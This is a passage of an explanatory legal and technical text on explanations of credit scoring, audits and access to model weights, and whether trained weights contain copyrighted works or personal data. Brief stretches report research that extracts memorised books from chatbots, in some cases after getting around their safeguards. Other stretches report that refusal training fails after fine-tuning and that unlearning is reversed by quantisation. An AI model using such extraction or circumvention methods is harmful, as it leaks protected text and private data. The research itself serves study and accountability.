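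Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria ordered something very similar. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and was refused every time. The court ordered the credit bureau to state, for each item of data about her, what her score would have been without it. If leaving out similar items one at a time made no difference to the score, the bureau had to leave them out together. It also had to pay her €3,000 in damages.

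The five-factor scorecard shows why the court added the instruction about similar items. It gives an applicant nine points for having any previous delinquencies, regardless of how many. If the 40-year-old applicant with 14 points had two old delinquencies, leaving out either one would not change the score, and the applicant might conclude that neither mattered, even though leaving out both would lower the score to 5.

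With a neural network, the effects of different items can also overlap. In the two-unit credit network, these are the scores for a borrower who uses half the credit limit and has a past delinquency:

| Data left out | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | |
| The delinquency | −1 | 10 |
| Credit use | 3 | 6 |
| Both | −2 | 11 |

Leaving out each item separately lowers the score by 10 and 6, a total of 16, but leaving out both lowers it by only 11. A borrower would therefore be wrong to read 10 and 6 as the two items' shares of the score, even though every figure is correct. "Without" is also ambiguous. Here it means setting an input to zero, which makes sense for credit use but not for age. A bureau could instead replace a missing age with the average, or with whatever value makes age look least important.

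A single letter with such an explanation can also reveal the entire model. The logistic regression from the section on copying, for example, estimates the risk of default from credit use and the size of the mortgage. An applicant who uses the whole credit limit and has a mortgage of twice their income has a risk of 88.1%. Without credit use it would be 50%, and without the mortgage 26.9%. Converting these risks as before gives 2, 0 and −1. The first two numbers differ by 2, so credit use has a weight of 2. The first and third differ by 3 for a mortgage of twice income, so the mortgage has a weight of 1.5. The constant must then be −3.

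In general, a letter about *d* inputs contains *d* + 1 scores, the same number that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy such a model. Most scorecards are safer because they sort values into bands, so a letter reveals only the points for the bands the applicant falls into.

### How German and Austrian courts have applied the ruling

Courts disagreed at first. In April 2025, a few weeks before the Bayreuth decision, the regional court LG München II (2025) dismissed a similar claim, holding that a bureau could withhold its algorithm as a trade secret.

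In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, must explain a consumer's credit score but could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the consumer had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. The judges said SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score, explain why they help to predict default, and describe how changes in the consumer's data would alter the result.

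The judges were also unpersuaded by SCHUFA's secrecy claim because the company had already announced a new score that people could calculate themselves. The new score uses 12 criteria with published points, whereas the old system had more than 250 possible factors. It is harder for a company to argue that explaining its old model would be ruinous once it has shown that it can do business with a readable one.

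Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on SCHUFA in October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case of a man who received a letter listing his estimated probabilities of meeting his obligations. For enquiries from the same bank, these ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The letter also included ratings of types of data, such as earlier payment problems, on a scale from "++" to "–".

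The judges found that such a letter would be inadequate if SCHUFA's score had led to a refusal. SCHUFA would then have to explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and why the scores differ so much. It would not have to give the man a formula, but it could not refuse to explain by referring generally to trade secrets. The judges sent the case back to the court in Dresden to establish, among other things, whether the scores had harmed him.

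People can demand the explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score in a decision that went against them, and this condition is controversial. They rarely know how a bank decides, so the judges made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a bank a score and the bank turned the person down around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder rule", with the score as the lightning and the refusal as the thunder. Hubrig welcomes the rule but objects that citizens can now find out how the system works only after it has harmed them. The restriction has some basis in the GDPR, which guarantees this information only for automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but it prevents people from using this right to learn how a score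 works before they apply for a flat.

The judges also rejected a right to information about how scientifically sound the score is. A refused applicant can therefore learn why a model rated them as a high risk, but not whether its ratings are reliable. For example, no explanation of an individual score would have revealed how weak Rotterdam's fraud model was.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general statistics that apply equally to many people do not become personal data when a credit bureau uses them to calculate someone's score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*. A man had asked a bureau for the statistical values used to calculate his score, arguing that they were data about him because the bureau had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that the score itself is personal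 data, but left open whether the bureau must disclose the statistical values as part of explaining its logic. If other courts follow this ruling, people will have to rely on the right to an explanation to learn anything about the general patterns a model applies to them.

A new German provision on scoring, § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities, describes it as a further exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions. The exception should not weaken the right to an explanation because, as Pfitzer notes, the Federal Court of Justice considers the lawfulness of the automated decision irrelevant to that right.

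### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR helps people after a decision has been made about them, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to document those systems for the authorities. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2027.

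The provider of a high-risk system must describe its general logic, its main design choices, what it is designed to optimise, its training data, and how accurate it is for the groups it will be used on. Most of this documentation goes to the authorities, not the public. People affected by a decision can ask the company using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, a case that often falls outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

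Besides documents, authorities that supervise high-risk systems are entitled to full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as their work requires it. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess whether the system complies with the Act and if testing and documents have proved insufficient.

The article of the Act that grants authorities access to source code does not mention weights. Source code is the wrong thing to reserve for last when a model is learned, because an authority that had both the code and the training data could probably train only a similar model, not the one that turned the applicant down. By contrast, notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale, can as a last resort get access to the trained model "including its relevant parameters". But providers of credit-scoring systems assess their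 own compliance, so no notified body examines their models. An authority that wanted the weights would have to rely on its general powers to demand information.

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. Their providers must keep records of the architecture, number of weights, training process and computation used, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through a query interface or other technical means, including the source code.

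Providers that publish the weights and architecture under an open licence don't have to prepare the technical records, unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let other engineers study the model, but it does little for anyone who wants a readable account of what the model has learned.

The Act also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, keep trade secrets and source code confidential and secure, and delete data they no longer need. A provider would still have to trust each authority's security if it handed over its weights, which is a good reason for officials to inspect them on the provider's premises.

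### Why source code was enough for BOSCO

In one European case, source code was the right thing to request. Spanish energy companies use government software called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, found that BOSCO was rejecting some eligible people and requested its source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access, reasoning that citizens must be able to check software used to make decisions about their rights.

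BOSCO's programmers translated legal conditions, such as income limits and family size, into instructions, and the program learned nothing from data. If the code sets a lower income limit for the discount than the law does, a reader can find the wrong line by comparing the code with the law, and can identify the people affected.

The same order would reveal much less about a learned model, because the code leaves out the numbers set by training. This is why reporters could not calculate anyone's score from Rotterdam's training code. A transparency law written with programs like BOSCO in mind therefore needs to cover the trained model too, or at least grant the right to run it.

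### The United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. The official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give just "length of residence" as a reason. An applicant who has just moved may guess what this means, but someone who has lived at the same address for 20 years could not tell whether the model had made a mistake.

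People can also challenge public authorities under the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures. Eric Loomis did so after a Wisconsin judge referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, a scoring tool used in courts, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the company that made COMPAS kept the calculation secret.

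In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis because he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning that the method is secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals. The court's first reason is weak because Loomis could check whether the inputs were right but not whether the program combined them sensibly. The warning tells judges about this problem but gives them no way to solve it.

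Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district used secret software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district would not promptly correct mistakes it found, because a correction meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

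In May 2017, a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and wrote that the proper remedy would be to stop the district from basing employment decisions on them. The district settled that October, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified. This remedy is appealing for models that nobody can explain, because the owner keeps the weights and the authority has to find another basis for its decisions. But Houston could manage without the software, and a court would find it harder to impose the same remedy on an authority with no practical alternative.

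A US court that needs to see a secret can issue a protective order, which limits who may examine the material and how. Typically, experts who have promised confidentiality read source code on a computer without an internet connection and may print only a few pages. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered such access for the defence in a murder case that relied on TrueAllele, a program for interpreting mixed DNA samples. The program's developer had estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

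In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to similar conditions for inspecting its training data. Permission only to read a file of weights would be almost worthless. A useful order would let the experts run the model on inputs of their choice and record its activations, and would give them enough time and computing power to do so.

Protective orders help only people who are already in court. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, is meant to provide regular outside checks on the largest developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they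 know the standards. The audits will reveal more if the auditors can examine the weights as well as the paperwork, and if they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

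## Does the law treat the weights as containing what was learned?

If a model's weights contain a song, a company that publishes the weights also distributes the song, and a company that keeps them on a server is storing a copy of it. The songwriter could ask a court to stop both. A developer that loses such a case and can't remove the song may have to delete the whole model. Someone whose address is in the weights could likewise demand its erasure. If the weights hold only general patterns, these people can still object to the model's output or to how the developer got its training data, but they have no claim against the weights themselves.

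In November 2025, courts in London and Munich answered the question a week apart and reached opposite results.

### How much of a book can come out?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models that anyone can download. The researchers moved a window through the text of each book. At each position, they gave the model the first half of the window and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens.

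For a 50-token passage to come out at least half the time, the model must give each token an average probability of

0.5^(1/50) ≈ 98.6%

If the average were 20%, the passage would come out about once in 10^35 attempts. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 reached the 50% mark for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Llama's developer, Meta. Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the web, which probably explains most of the difference.

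Commercial chatbots can also recite books, even though their developers try to prevent it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports how much of the same Harry Potter book four of them reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches:

| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
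| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence that the book is missing from its weights, because the model eventually refused to continue. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Room for thousands of books, but not for the training data

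Developers often reply that a model is far too small to contain its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can hold by training hundreds of small language models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing some of it. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

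For a model with eight billion weights, that gives

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained the Llama 3.1 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times the 3.6 gigabytes that the weights could memorise. But 3.6 gigabytes would still hold about 8,000 novels of 80,000 words, at about 450 kilobytes each, and more if the model compressed them.

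Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per weight to the model with eight billion weights is an extrapolation, since the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion. The figure also depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) traces the lower estimate of two bits, mentioned earlier, to experiments with invented facts instead of random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight when its models memorised random labels. At that rate, the model with eight billion weights could hold 0.8 gigabytes, still enough for well over a thousand novels.

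One model can therefore store both copies and patterns. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorise until they are full and then begin to generalise, storing less about individual examples. A model trained on far more text than it can hold has to learn most of it as patterns, but it can still memorise passages that are repeated often. Llama contains most of what made *Sandman Slim* useful for training, such as grammar and the conventions of fantasy novels, without containing the novel itself. For Harry Potter, it also contains much of the text.

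### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT recited lyrics by nine German authors in response to simple prompts. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, a Munich court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. It therefore found that the models' parameters were a "reproduction in any form" under EU copyright law, even though they store the words only as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for the tokens of the memorised lyrics were often close to 100%.

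OpenAI relied on an exception that lets developers copy works for text and data mining. The court said that mining means analysing works, and that a copy that remains in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* describes this as good news for developers, since the ruling allows training as long as the model doesn't memorise the works.

That reading now looks optimistic. In July 2026, the same chamber ruled against Suno, whose model generates songs from short text prompts. Conventus Law reports that the judges again accepted the exception in principle, but added that it would not cover training on protected works if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. No developer of a large model has shown that it can rule out memorisation.

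GEMA gave Suno's model the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but no musical notes. The model returned recognisable versions of the original melodies. Many tunes would fit the same words, so the judges concluded that the melodies must have come from the model.

Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. The judges answered that GEMA claimed only six songs were in the parameters. That answer is right, and it also applies to the eight-billion-weight model and its thousands of novels. The judges compared the weights to two kinds of file that still count as copies, a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file and an MP3, which leaves out sounds people can barely hear.

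The comparison with an MP3 is weaker in one respect, because an MP3 plays the same song every time, while GEMA had to repeat some prompts up to 176 times. The judges considered this irrelevant to whether the song was in the model, because a copy doesn't have to be repeatable on demand. But they found that Suno had not "made it available" in the legal sense, because someone who needs 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever they like. GEMA still won that part of the case under a broader right, because Suno was holding the songs ready for users.

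### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any of the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, she considered the weights the product of statistical patterns, and copying during training did not turn them into a copy. Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over generated pictures that showed its watermark. The model had learned to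 draw the watermark because it was repeated across a great many of Getty's photographs.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* points out that the courts saw very different evidence of what prompts could make the models output, and applied different concepts of reproduction. The Munich judges saw lyrics that the model had output. The London judge had no comparable evidence, and nobody knows how she would have ruled if Getty had shown her a list of photographs the model could recreate.

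| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics | Melodies | Photographs |
| Did the claimant argue that the weights stored them? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the weights a copy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| State of the case | Under appeal | Not final | Appeal heard in November 2026 |

Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) confirmed in August that the OpenAI ruling was under appeal. Getty's appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it will not settle whether developers may train models on protected works in the United Kingdom.

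The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany, but its first case on generative AI may not. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), the court's adviser recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on these articles. Szpunar discussed the trained model anyway, but warned that some of the opinion's views on training were provisional. The rest of the opinion concerns articles that Gemini looks up on the web while answering. These are outside the weights, so the judges can rule on them without deciding what a model contains. Their judgment is still pending.

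### Does it matter how easily the text comes out?

Critics of the Munich rulings make two arguments. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it, but the same is true of MP3s and encrypted files, which can both contain songs. The better argument concerns models that recite lyrics only after very specific prompting. In that case, the critics would hold the user mainly responsible and require the developer to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates from the training data and filtering outputs. This might suit such a model, but it fits less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which continued Harry Potter when the researchers simply asked.

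US courts have not yet decided whether weights can be a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). Judges have only rejected the much broader claim that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data. The Munich judges applied US law to Suno's training in the United States, but they did not decide the status of the weights under that law. One of the oldest cases, brought by artists against Stability AI and others, will not reach its main pre-trial hearing until September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

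Cooper and Lemley expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases. Under this test, Llama 3.1 probably contains *Harry Potter* and probably doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*. Safeguards complicate the test. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not straightforward for an ordinary user, but it might have been for someone with the weights. The same weights might then count as a copy once their owner published them, but not while users could reach them only through a filter.

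In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń raises a similar concern, that the Munich approach favours closed models over open ones. A company that keeps its weights private can block recitations as it discovers them, whereas one that publishes them is responsible for everything they contain. This works against disclosure, since open weights allowed researchers to measure memorisation book by book.

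Even a perfect measurement of memorisation would not settle a copyright case. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) criticises many studies for blurring the line between memorisation, a technical property, and copying, a legal one. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four whole books, but only two were under copyright in the United States.

### Does a model contain personal data?

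European data protection authorities have had the same argument about personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority said that large language models store none. It reasoned that training breaks names into tokens and the weights record only how tokens relate to each other, so no fragment identifies anyone. On this view, people could demand that a company correct or erase what its chatbot says about them, but they would have no rights over the model. A company could be punished for training a model unlawfully, but it or anyone else could still use the model lawfully.

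The argument about tokens is weak, because Llama also processes Harry Potter as tokens and can still reproduce it. Hamburg also argued that extracting personal data from a model may take so much effort that the law can ignore the possibility. Whether it does depends on the model and the person. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Some of the sequences the team extracted came from a single document in the training data.

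In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded that those authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if, for everyone in the data, the probability of someone extracting their data from the weights and the probability of someone obtaining it through questions, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. The authorities must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

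This is a better test because evidence can show whether a model passes, but a general chatbot could hardly do so. Most can output a prime minister's date of birth, which is personal data even though it is public. A developer would also struggle to prove that the risk is insignificant for millions of less famous people. Testing the model with questions would not be enough, since it can contain facts that never appear in its answers.

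If the weights contain personal data, people's rights to access, correction and erasure could in principle apply to the model. The Board's opinion also says an authority can respond to unlawful training by imposing a fine, restricting the model's use, or ordering the company to erase the unlawfully used data. If that isn't enough, the authority can order the company to erase the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

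### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models without deciding what the weights contain. Its 2019 order required Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from that data.

The FTC next accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading customers about face recognition and of keeping their photos after they had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. The FTC reached similar settlements in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected data from young children without their parents' consent, and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over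 face recognition in its shops.

These orders treat a model as the proceeds of unlawful conduct, so the FTC doesn't have to show that Everalbum's models had memorised a single face. That is a great advantage, because such evidence is hard to find among millions of weights. Deleting the model also removes the benefit of breaking the law, whereas a company that deletes only the photos keeps what it learned from them. The drawback is that everything the model learned from lawful data is deleted too. That seems acceptable for a face recognition system built largely from customers' photos, but for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, such an order would destroy the entire product even if only a small share of the data was unlawful.

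US copyright law allows something similar. Judges can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them, so they might be able to order a model's weights destroyed even if the weights are not copies themselves. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked for the company's GPT models to be destroyed. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors was much narrower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and had to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it kept its models.

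### Can a court order a company to remove one song?

According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, the ruling requires Suno to stop storing the six works in its model as parameters or other data structures, and to stop offering that model in Germany, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. Suno therefore couldn't keep its German customers just by moving the model to servers abroad.

A filter that blocks the six melodies would change what Suno's users hear but leave the songs in the weights, which is what the court objected to. Training a model to refuse has the same weakness. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which decline direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. After further training on some books, the models reproduced passages from others word for word.

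Okoń doubts that developers can remedy the problem by selectively removing memorised content such as the songs, and most of the evidence supports this. In 2024, a benchmark called MUSE tested eight unlearning methods on models that had learned news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced recitation to some degree, but they often made the models worse at other things, and they worked poorly with large amounts of material or repeated removal requests. All but one also left strong statistical signs that the model had once learned the text.

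Some of the removal is also superficial. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models put through certain unlearning methods still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding them undid the change. Distilling the unlearned model into a new student model hides the knowledge much more thoroughly, as Lee and colleagues showed with Korean, but it takes a good deal of computation and reduces accuracy somewhat.

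The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the six songs, though copies can get back into the training data through covers and fan videos. A proof like ZkAudit's could show that the new data contained nothing similar to the songs. A developer could also give each source its own units when training a model, as Ghosal and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles. That would make a narrow court order much easier to obey, but it would not help with models already in use.

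Somebody then has to check that the songs are gone. Suppose a melody originally came out once in 176 attempts. Even if Suno had changed nothing, 176 further attempts would have a 37% chance of producing no match. To bring that chance below 5%, GEMA would need 526 attempts, since

(1 − 1/176)^526 ≈ 0.05

That would cover one prompt for one song. An expert with access to the weights could do better by calculating the melody's probability directly, as the researchers did with Harry Potter, and by testing whether a little more training brings the melody back.
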